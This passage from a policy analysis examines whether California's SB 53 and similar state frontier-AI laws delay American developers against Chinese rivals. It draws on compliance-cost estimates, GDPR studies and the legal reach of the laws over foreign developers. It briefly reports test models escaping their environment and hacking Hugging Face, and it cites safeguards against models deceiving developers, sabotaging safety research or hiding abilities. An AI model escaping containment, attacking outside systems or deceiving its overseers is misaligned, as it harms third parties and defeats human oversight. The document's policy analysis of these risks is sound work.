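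| Describe how the company secures model weights | Eleven of the twelve policies covered this | A public description, but no minimum standard |
| Publish a transparency report | Many developers published model or system cards, in varying detail | A deadline: no later than release |
| Keep the framework up to date | All twelve policies provided for updates | A yearly review, and published reasons for material changes |
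| Assess risks from internal use | Some policies required safeguards during development | Regular confidential summaries for the state |
| Report critical safety incidents | Companies largely chose what to disclose | Compulsory reports with deadlines |
| Protect whistleblowers | State law protected employees who reported lawbreaking | Protection for reporting catastrophic dangers, and an anonymous internal channel |

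The newest duties, in the last three rows, are the least likely to delay a model. A company must run the tests its framework promises and report the results before or at release, and these duties have the most precedent.

Incident reporting is probably the largest change. Even in April 2026, Google wrote only that it would "aim" to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. xAI's December framework said it "may" notify law enforcement about an imminent threat. SB 53 removes that discretion for incidents it covers. Wiener's office calls the law's duty to report a model that dangerously deceives its own developer a world first.

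However, the duty does not cover every serious incident. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, but The Next Web reports that SB 53 did not require a report, because the law counts a loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed.

### How far to believe the companies

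Anthropic had reasons to say the law would impose little burden. It wanted Newsom to sign the bill, and a law requiring its competitors to publish what it already published would burden them more than it burdened Anthropic. The company was fairly open about this competitive interest, arguing that without SB 53 laboratories might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs in order to compete". Companies that oppose a law have the opposite incentive and may exaggerate its burden. OpenAI's concession about large firms is more credible than most of these statements because it weakened the company's own argument.

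Developers' safety policies also differ in what they cover. METR looked for nine common elements in each policy, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and a schedule for testing. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had all nine. xAI's had six and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during tests, and a schedule for testing.

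Policies with the same elements could also cover different risks. According to METR's summary, Meta's policy covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, but not loss of control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, so Meta would have had to add to its policy. METR also compared written policies, which are weaker evidence than companies' actions.

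These differences affect the American lead only if the law delays the company in front. If Anthropic reaches a given capability level first and already does what the law requires, extra work at Meta or xAI doesn't change the lead. The differences would matter if the leading company also had the weakest practices. But if ARI is right about how little a company has to promise in its framework, SB 53 wouldn't force even that company to add much testing.

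### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-known test of whether companies follow their frameworks came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this was the first launch it had treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

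The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law by violating its own framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI released such a model without these safeguards.

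OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. Its tests had indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and its safety advisers had reached the same conclusion. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

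The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. Even if it was ambiguous, the critics have a good argument that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. It is harder to say whether the company broke the law, because that would depend on how a court read the framework.

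The dispute resumed in July, when Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned behavior during large-scale use of models by its own staff.

California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 so far. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Criterion AI, citing a February 2026 Reuters interview, described Attorney General Rob Bonta's plans for an AI oversight program and an investigation of xAI, but that investigation concerned sexual images generated by Grok, not catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports it has reviewed, which may show how often companies report problems but not which companies do.

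OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without first settling whether SB 53 required a delay. If the Midas Project is right, the law required OpenAI to wait until the safeguards were ready or it had changed its framework, but OpenAI did neither. Since OpenAI's own reading required no delay, the dispute provides no evidence that SB 53 slowed this release, whichever side is right. A successful lawsuit could slow later releases by giving companies more reason to wait when the wording of a promise is unclear.

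### Safeguards can delay research without a law

OpenAI slowed down later in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with California's reporting rules. In August it said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

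According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is some of the best evidence that safety measures can delay the development of capabilities. A two-week pause in one kind of training is more than a fifth of the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it does not necessarily delay a finished model by two weeks.

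SB 53 accounts for at most part of this delay. METR's excerpts from OpenAI's framework show that, before the law took effect, the company required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level. SB 53 made that commitment enforceable, so it caused a delay only to the extent that OpenAI would otherwise have broken or weakened the commitment. OpenAI also had strong reasons to improve security regardless of California's requirements, because its models had hacked another company.

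OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, because extra staff, technology and review committees "slow down development". He also thought the safeguards might be necessary.

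The request shows why it can be misleading to say that a law matches existing practice. A rule can require little new work from OpenAI, which has already built the monitoring, while forcing a competitor to start from nothing. A rule can also match what the leading company does and still be much more demanding than anything in SB 53. The Next Web reported that California's legislative session was in its final days and that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

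### When an old promise starts to cost days

Existing practice predicts the law's effect well in its first year but less well in later years, when a company may want to drop a promise. Anthropic presented the law's restriction on dropping promises as an advantage, saying it would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition intensified.

A simple calculation shows how this could affect the lead. Let q be the number of days of testing a company's framework promises before release, and p the number it would choose if it were free to release the model whenever it liked. Let r be the number of days it needs to change the promise. If q is greater than p, the delay the law causes is

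min(q − p, r).

A company that wants to stop testing early either finishes the tests it promised in its framework or revises the framework, whichever is quicker. Suppose it has promised 14 days of testing. If it would test for 14 days anyway, the law adds no delay. If a Chinese release makes it want to stop after four days, the law could delay the release by up to ten days, but by only three if the company can revise the framework in that time.

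The numbers are invented, but p is likely to fall when a competitor is close behind. Supporters of SB 53 want the law to work in that situation, and people who worry about China fear that it will. xAI's new framework suggests that r can be small for a company willing to make vaguer promises, although a company that values its reputation for safety may prefer to wait.

Some frameworks also become less demanding without being revised. When Google decides whether its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, it considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are. Google reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, releasing its own probably adds little risk. A strong Chinese open-weight model with weak safeguards could therefore let Google do less before a release and still fully comply with its framework.

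## What compliance costs in money and time

No company covered by SB 53 appears to have published what the law costs it. The existing estimates concern other laws, earlier drafts or the state's own spending. Most also measure money, but the objection about competition with China concerns delay. Spending is a poor guide to delay, because a company can spend millions on compliance and still release its model on schedule, or miss its release date waiting for a step that costs almost nothing.

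In the California legislature, supporters and opponents of SB 53 argued about compliance costs without giving figures. The Assembly's floor analysis quotes the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry group, as saying the bill would take "significant time and resources". The group's letter also criticized a $100 million compute-cost threshold that was not in the version before the legislature. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". In Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University agreed with the sponsors that the companies were "basically already doing these things".

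Opponents of SB 1047 could cite *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a study by Encina Advisors that the California Chamber of Commerce hosts on its website. Encina predicted that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave the state, but it did not estimate the cost of compliance and conceded that the loss to California was difficult to quantify. It also thought that companies might well move to other American states, which would hurt California without reducing the American lead.

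### Estimates in hours

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has come closest to estimating what a frontier law would cost. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), he called compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable" and tried another method, asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours it would take to comply with three rules. Two were California privacy rules, on risk assessments and on automated decisions. The third was a proposed federal rule that would have required companies with advanced models or very large computing clusters to answer a quarterly survey from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

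| Rule | Official hours, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal survey of AI developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate these costs. The first-year figures only partly support this, because ChatGPT's estimates were below the official figure for the federal survey and mostly below it for automated decisions. The models agreed more closely about later years. For the privacy risk assessments, officials expected 18 to 36 hours a year, while ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150 and the other two models estimated 150 to 240.

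The federal survey is the most relevant of the three because it was aimed at the same kind of company as SB 53. The official figure was 5,000 hours a year for all respondents combined, and officials expected between zero and 15 respondents. Rinehart divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours each. With only five respondents, it would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate. Several trade associations told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a crypto payments company, which was not a frontier developer, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

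Official figures deserve some distrust because they can be too low or too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart applied a similar method to the RAISE Act. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee. This seems to be the only published estimate of a developer's compliance burden under one of these frontier laws, and it covers the Act's first version, before New York removed the outside audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

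Rinehart took the wide range in the chatbots' estimates as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be in practice, but it may only show that chatbots are bad at this task. They had no company's records to work from, and they estimated the total work of compliance rather than the work a company would have to add. The added work could be much less for a company that already publishes a safety framework and system cards.

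Other laws can look far more expensive because they cover far more companies. California's privacy law applies to 52,326 businesses, which is how Rinehart arrives at costs in the billions. *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used chatbots to estimate the cost of a California bill on automated decisions, and reported $2 million to $6 million per company over ten years, or $200,000 to $600,000 a year. That would be a serious expense for a small employer, but a frontier developer would barely notice it.

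### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice would be the best comparison, because companies have already had to write frameworks and model reports to follow it. But according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code contains no cost estimate, only a statement that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". No company that signed it seems to have published its costs.

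Gounardes and Bores (2025), the RAISE Act's sponsors, argued in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that dozens of developers had voluntarily signed the EU's code of practice, so the claim that such rules were impossible to follow "was always a lie". The signatures suggest that complying costs these companies less than the European market is worth to them, but that sets only a very loose upper limit on the cost. Most of the signatories also don't face the code's demanding part, the safety and security chapter, which is relevant only to a small number of providers with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page.

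### What the states will spend

Legislative analysts estimated California's own costs with some care but said almost nothing about developers' costs. In August 2025 the Assembly Appropriations Committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce SB 53. The committee also listed $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster unrelated to compliance.

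The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's request for the 2026–27 budget year: $2.2 million for eight posts at the Department of Justice, and $618,000 for two more at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries. The total of about $2.8 million would come from the state's general fund, so it is a cost of SB 53 to the state rather than to the industry.

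In New York, developers pay for administrative costs through an assessment, the "required share" in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. If New York's office cost as much as California's and five developers split the bill equally, each would owe about $560,000 a year, which is comparable to Rinehart's estimates of the cost of the paperwork. Illinois also charges a fee with its disclosure statement, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments.

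### A compliance team of fifty

No company has published its compliance costs, so the best available approach is to assume a high figure and see whether even that would matter. A developer that employed 50 people full time on state frontier laws, at $500,000 each including overheads, would spend $25 million a year.

Both assumptions are deliberately high. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, the team works 100,000 hours, about 36 times the top of Rinehart's range for the RAISE Act. The assumed salary is above the $215,968 average wage that Encina Advisors reported for the part of California's research industry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, although lawyers and safety researchers at those companies surely earn more than that average.

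The table covers two developers, one with $50 billion in annual revenue and one that has just passed $500 million. The $50 billion is half the combined figure Huxiu gave for OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026. The table prices Rinehart's hours at $250 each, the same rate as the team's. It bases SB 1047's penalty on a $170 million training run, the earlier estimate for a run at the compute threshold.

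| Expense | Amount | Share of $50 billion in revenue | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,810 hours of work, Rinehart's highest figure | $0.7 million | 0.001% | 0.14% |
| Team of 50 | $25 million | 0.05% | 5% |
| Largest fine for one violation in California | $1 million | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Largest fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.006% | 0.6% |
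| Largest fine for a repeat violation under SB 1047 | $51 million | 0.1% | 10% |

Even the inflated team would be a negligible expense for the larger company, which earns the equivalent of the maximum California fine in about eleven minutes. For the smaller company, a team of 50 would cost 5 percent of revenue, which would hurt. It wouldn't hire that many people, but much of the work is the same whatever the company's size, because a framework has to cover the same ten subjects. Five people would cost it 0.5 percent of revenue. Relative to size, the burden is therefore heavier on developers just above the threshold, which is a fair complaint about competition among American companies. It has little bearing on the American lead unless one of those developers is among the leaders.

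Training budgets are a stricter test than revenue, because money spent on compliance could have bought computing power. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate that a training run at the 10^26 threshold would have cost about $70 million in mid-2024. The team of 50 would cost more than a third of that, and about 15 percent as much as a $170 million run. The leading developers presumably spend much more on training. The team would cost 2.5 percent of a $1 billion annual training budget and 0.25 percent of a $10 billion one.

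### Additional states and the Illinois audit

Complying with a second state's law should cost much less than complying with the first. Morrison Foerster calls the frameworks and transparency reports required by California and New York "identical", so a company can write each document once. In 2025, when all the texts were different, *SB 53 FAQs* also predicted that California's bill would add a "minimal" cost for a developer that already complied with the New York and Michigan bills. New York mainly adds the register, the assessment, another agency to send summaries to and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

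Illinois is different because it requires an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls "a significant new obligation". There seems to be no published estimate of what the audit will cost, and no estimate could draw on experience yet because the first audits under the Act are due in 2028.

As a guess, suppose ten auditors work 500 hours each at $500 an hour, for a fee of $2.5 million. If every two hours of auditor time also take one hour of the developer's staff time, that adds 2,500 staff hours, worth $625,000. The total of about $3.1 million is 0.006 percent of revenue for the $50 billion company and 0.6 percent for the $500 million one. The fee could be higher at first, because few people understand frontier safety well enough to check it, and many of them work for the developers.

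The staff hours may matter more than the fee. If 20 safety researchers shared the work, each would lose about three weeks. A company can probably schedule the audit away from a major launch, but one that releases models every few weeks has no quiet period.

### How money becomes delay

The most direct way for spending to slow a developer is through computing power. Suppose a company takes the whole cost of compliance out of its training budget, and let s be the share of the budget it loses. If its training compute would otherwise grow 4.1-fold a year, the rate Andreessen Horowitz cited, the loss sets it back by

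365 × ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(4.1) days,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a $1 billion training budget and the team of 50, s is 0.025 and the delay is about six and a half days. With a $10 billion budget, it is about 16 hours. The delay does not build up from year to year as long as compliance takes the same share of the budget.

A delay of six and a half days would be a tenth of the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is more than defenders of these laws would probably expect. But that estimate assumes that the laws lead the company to hire 50 people it would not otherwise have hired, that its training budget is fairly small for a frontier developer, and that it covers the expense by cutting only computing power. If the laws add five employees rather than 50, the delay falls to about 16 hours, even with the smaller budget. A company short of chips rather than cash might lose no time,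 since the $25 million could not have bought it more chips.

### Work that a release has to wait for

Most of the 2,810 hours of compliance work that Rinehart counts needn't delay a launch, because tasks such as writing the framework, training staff and keeping records aren't tied to one. If ten people had to do all the work between the last safety test and the launch, the model would be seven weeks late.

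The work that can hold up a release is whatever remains of the transparency report once the final test results are in. Even then, the company has other things to finish before a launch, such as setting prices and preparing its servers. If the report needs w more days and the rest of the launch needs k, the delay is

max(0, w − k).

If a report needs three more days and the servers need five more days to be ready, the report doesn't delay the launch. If the servers need only one, the report delays it by two days. Time spent on safety tests belongs in this calculation only if the company would have skipped or shortened the tests without the law.

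A rich company can also pay to shorten the wait, w. The developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If a new model would raise that by 1 percent, each day of waiting costs the company $1.37 million, and the team of 50 would pay for itself by saving 18 or 19 days a year. A leading company therefore has good reason to overstaff its compliance team, and a large compliance budget may mean that the paperwork causes very little delay.

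Some steps don't get faster with more people. A senior executive may have to approve the report, and lawyers and researchers may disagree about what to redact. Bloomberg Law listed trade secret protection among the tricky questions companies faced seven weeks before SB 53 took effect, and a company has to settle that question for each report before publishing. The scarcest people are probably the safety researchers who understand the results, and they can't test the next model while they are summarizing tests of the current one.

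An incident could also interrupt a launch. Engineers who understand the failure would spend time preparing a report to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, but they would presumably already be working on the failure.

A developer could easily measure these delays by comparing, for each release since January 2026, the date of the last test result, the date the report was ready and the date the model could otherwise have launched. No covered developer appears to have published those dates or named a release that SB 53's paperwork held up. Companies that oppose state laws have a reason to publicize such a delay, so their silence is evidence that the delays have been small. The evidence is weak, because a company might not want to admit that its safety report was late. The training pauses that developers have announced were their own decisions. The best measurements of how regulation affects companies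 come from older laws in other industries.

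## What earlier regulation did to the firms it covered

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is among the regulations economists have studied most closely. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It governs how organizations collect, store and use personal data, and it applies to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU.

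Several of these studies use a method known as difference-in-differences. A plain before-and-after comparison would blame GDPR for everything else that changed in 2018. Researchers therefore take one group that the law covers and a similar group that it doesn't, and compare how much each changed:

effect = (E₁ − E₀) − (A₁ − A₀)

Here E is the average for European firms, A is the average for American firms, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the law. Suppose European firms' stored data grew from 100 units to 120, while American firms' grew from 100 to 150. The estimated effect is 20 − 50 = −30 units, even though the European firms store more than before. The method works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether the groups moved together before the law.

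### Investment in young companies

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture funding in Europe with funding in the United States and the rest of the world. After GDPR took effect, European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to ventures elsewhere. The effect was much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when companies knew the law was coming but did not yet have to obey it. It was largest for newer companies, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers.

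The size of the effect differs between versions of the study. MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding* reports early figures of 17.6 percent fewer deals and 39.6 percent less money per deal. The number of deals fell by 19 percent for companies up to three years old. For the published version, AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR* reports a 36 percent relative fall in investment. The data end less than a year after the law took effect, according to the publisher, INFORMS, so they can't show whether investment later recovered.

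American investors may have moved some of their money from European ventures to American ones after GDPR. According to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), they made about 200 deals a month in American ventures in 2014 and about 350 after GDPR, while their monthly deals in European ventures fell from around 80 to 50. If an investor moves a deal from Berlin to Boston, the European count falls and the American count rises, so the gap between them overstates what Europe lost. The gap is still the right measure for a question about relative position.

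*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) also found that American investors became less likely to lead a European funding round or to finance one alone. Lead investors evaluate the company and organize the other investors, so Europe lost some expertise along with the money.

### Apps that disappeared

The most dramatic estimates come from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), in which Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that new arrivals fell by half. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

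GDPR required developers to ask permission before using people's data for purposes such as targeted advertising, and to let users see, correct and erase that data, as NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* explains. For a small app developer who relied on advertising income, complying could easily cost more than the app earned.

A third of the apps did disappear around May 2018, but the study had no unaffected group for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many would have gone anyway. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues persuasively that the study also left out a key variable, that other causes may better explain the disappearances, and that the estimate for apps leaving the store is therefore probably too high.

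### Data and computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of monthly records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with American firms that were in the same industry and had similar earlier cloud usage. The sample contains 37,304 firms, from software companies to manufacturers. The European and American firms had followed similar trends before GDPR.

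In the first year after GDPR took effect, European firms stored 12.9 percent less data than they would have if they had kept pace with American firms. In the second year the gap was 25.7 percent. Computing fell by 7.8 percent and then 15.4 percent, although GDPR barely regulates it. Firms use data and computing together and can't easily replace one with the other, so firms that stored less data also had less to process. The results also held among firms that used only one cloud provider.

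GDPR raised the cost of data by an estimated 22.4 percent on average. But data make up a fairly small share of what firms spend on data and computing, which is itself a small share of their total costs. The estimated increase in production costs was therefore only 0.62 percent for software firms, 0.16 percent for other service firms and 0.08 percent for manufacturers. Across all the European firms in these industries, that increase still came to €18.1 billion a year.

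The cost of data rose by about 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and about 14 percent for the largest fifth. The study excludes multinationals, a serious gap for anyone interested in companies like Google, although Demirer and colleagues expect the effect on multinationals to be below average because they tend to be large. The cost estimates also exclude any effect on innovation.

### French firms that stay small

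The best evidence on innovation comes from French labor law, which becomes much more demanding when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, form a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) used patents to measure innovation at 182,347 French firms between 1994 and 2007. Larger firms were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share that did dropped sharply just below 50 employees. Among 20,640 exporting manufacturers, a 10 percent increase in demand in a firm's export markets led to about 1.1 percent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently because they did not want to grow past the regulatory threshold at 50.

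To estimate the cost to the whole economy, the economists treated the rules as a tax on profits, τ. Patents rise with firm size on both sides of the threshold, but the slope above it is only 0.949 times the slope below it. In their model,

0.949 = (1 − τ)^(1/(η − 1)),

where η describes how quickly research becomes more expensive as a firm tries to do more of it. They took η = 1.5 from earlier research, which makes the exponent 2 and τ about 0.026. The rules therefore acted like a 2.6 percent tax on profits, which in the model reduces innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent.

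That last figure is quite uncertain. When the economists allowed for statistical error in the slopes, the middle half of their estimates ran from about 1 percent to 10.5 percent. Setting η to 2 would halve the loss. The harm was confined to incremental patents. A firm near the threshold had little reason to pursue a small improvement that would push it to 51 employees, but a breakthrough could still be worth pursuing. GDPR may have had the opposite effect. Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* reports that some firms moved from radical new products towards incremental improvements.

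### AI models that reached Europe late

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, provides some direct evidence about AI releases. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, compared with the United States. Of the 68 cases in total, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation.

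Data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, was the main obstacle to launching on time. According to Euronews (2026), GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, although companies often cite both the Act and the data protection rules as reasons for late launches. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

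Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was the highest-ranked model in the world. That wait was longer than the 64-day lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. But Anthropic already had the model, Americans were using it, and European developers could build on it from the first day. The companies also seem to be getting better at avoiding delays. In the first five months of 2026, they did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

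None of this evidence can show whether SB 53 delayed a release. GovAI measured Europe's delay from the American launch, so if California's law had postponed that launch by ten days, the measured delay would have been the same or shorter. An American company may also find it harder to leave California out of a launch than to leave out France.

Surveys suggest wider effects on small firms. Nearly 60 percent of small European technology companies told The App Association, a trade group, that regulation had delayed their products (Jones 2025, *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*). But 44 percent of small American companies said the same. The trade group opposes heavy regulation of its members, and a company's own account of a delay doesn't establish the cause.

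### Studies that find little harm

In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) use 4.7 million European patent applications to argue that EU regulation mostly does not hold innovation back. After GDPR, European patents in privacy technology grew by 22.6 percent and American ones by 47.4 percent. But among patents with international teams or owners, which the paper treats as a sign of higher quality, European patents grew by 70.9 percent and American ones by 44.2 percent.

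European patenting never fell in absolute terms after GDPR, but that is a weak test of the law's effect. A law can slow growth without reversing it, and difference-in-differences analysis is designed to detect that kind of slowdown. Privacy patents are also an odd way to judge GDPR, since the law created demand for privacy technology while imposing costs on everyone else.

Their evidence on the AI Act is weaker still. They measure its effect from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021, three years before the EU adopted the law, and have only one year of patent data after the proposal. European AI patents grew faster than American ones, but the difference from what they expected without the Act was not statistically significant. A study of AI in healthcare, summarized by the Social Science Research Council, also found no lasting change in most of its data after the EU announced the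 Act. Both studies suggest that the prospect of the law did not deter people, but neither tests what happened once companies had to comply.

Environmental rules are a more hopeful precedent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a review of 58 studies, which found that environmental rules consistently encourage innovation. This makes sense for pollution limits, because a company can comply by inventing a cleaner process. A company that must publish a safety framework has much less to invent, except perhaps better ways to test models.

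### What carries over to the state AI laws

The older rules differ from the frontier laws in whom they cover, what they require and how their costs grow.

| | GDPR | French labor rules | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | More than 20 million | Firms with at least 50 employees | A handful of AI developers |
| Main requirements | Protect personal data and limit its use | Works council, safety committee, union representative | Publish safety documents and report incidents |
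| What makes costs grow | More data | A larger payroll | More models, but not much else |

GDPR's effect on software firms' total costs is a better guide to what SB 53 might do than its effect on computing. European firms used less computing because GDPR made data more expensive. SB 53 doesn't restrict training data or chips, so there is no obvious reason for it to have the same effect. If it did reduce a frontier developer's training compute by the same 15.4 percent, and compute would otherwise have grown 4.1-fold a year, the developer would fall about 40 days behind, which is most of the lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the developer instead lost 0.62 percent of its training budget, in line with the increase in software firms' total costs, it would fall behind by about a day and a half.

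GDPR penalties are also much larger than California's. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's global revenue, and Meta received one of €1.2 billion in 2023. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 4 percent is $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. A company facing a fine that large has much more reason to delay a launch for legal review.

The French result is more worrying for supporters of the state laws because it concerns innovation. A 5.7 percent slowdown in American AI research would set developers back about 21 days a year and erase a 64-day lead in roughly three years. But the state laws would have to be as burdensome as the French ones to cause a slowdown that large. For a developer with $10 billion in profit, a 2.6 percent tax would be $260 million a year, about ten times the cost of even a 50-person compliance team. In the French model, a burden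 a tenth as large would reduce innovation by roughly half a percent, or two days a year.

Even two days is probably an overestimate. The French rules keep reducing the reward for growth, because a firm that doubles its payroll also has to double its minimum works council budget. An AI developer that doubles its revenue still needs only one safety framework. The dip just below 50 employees also has little bearing on the American lead, because the leading developers are far above both thresholds.

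Opponents of the state laws are right that regulation can burden companies and hinder innovation, and the GDPR studies are good evidence that compliance is not always trivial. But GDPR hurt young or small companies most, and the frontier laws place few or no duties on such companies. Demirer and colleagues also cite research which found that GDPR made the online advertising market more concentrated, with the largest companies gaining ground on smaller rivals. In AI, the largest American companies determine the country's lead over China.

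The reduction in data storage under GDPR doubled between the first year and the second, as firms gradually changed how they worked. SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, so the lack of any visible delay so far is less reassuring than it would be after two or three years.

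## Whether the laws bind Chinese developers selling into the same markets

Like GDPR, the state frontier laws make no exception for foreign companies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to any "person" who has trained a frontier model, and has no clause limiting it to companies based in California or models offered there. The New York State Senate's text covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The law firm DLA Piper pointed out this difference in December 2025.

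California courts presume that a state law doesn't govern conduct outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant it to, a rule the state's Supreme Court applied in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). Because SB 53 is silent on its reach outside California, that presumption limits it. Anthropic and OpenAI develop their models in San Francisco, so the law covers almost everything they do, wherever they sell. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, acts inside California at most when it offers a model there, so the law covers only part of what it does.

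The Constitution also limits how heavily a state may burden trade beyond its borders, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The territorial clause in New York's RAISE Act could help it survive a challenge on this ground, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Perault and Ramaswamy complain that state AI laws burden even small developers with no ties to the state. But if a court stopped California from regulating developers elsewhere, a company in Hangzhou would be exempt from the state's AI laws, while one in San Francisco would still have to comply.

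### How a state reaches a foreign seller

Before California can collect a penalty from a foreign company, a court must have personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over that company. Since *International Shoe* (1945), the Supreme Court has required some real connection between the company and the state. In a suit to collect such a penalty, the company must have deliberately done business in California, and the suit must relate to that business.

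A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to Californians would probably meet this test. In *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025), the federal appeals court that covers California let a Californian sue a Canadian e-commerce company in the state over data it had taken from his phone during a purchase. The test is harder to meet when a developer sells through another company. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let an injured worker sue a British manufacturer in New Jersey, where its machine had arrived through an American distributor.

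The state must then deliver the court papers. If the developer has no American subsidiary or agent to receive them, the state normally has to send them through the Chinese government under an international treaty, which can take many months. China could refuse, for instance by arguing that a state's suit for penalties is not the kind of civil case the treaty covers.

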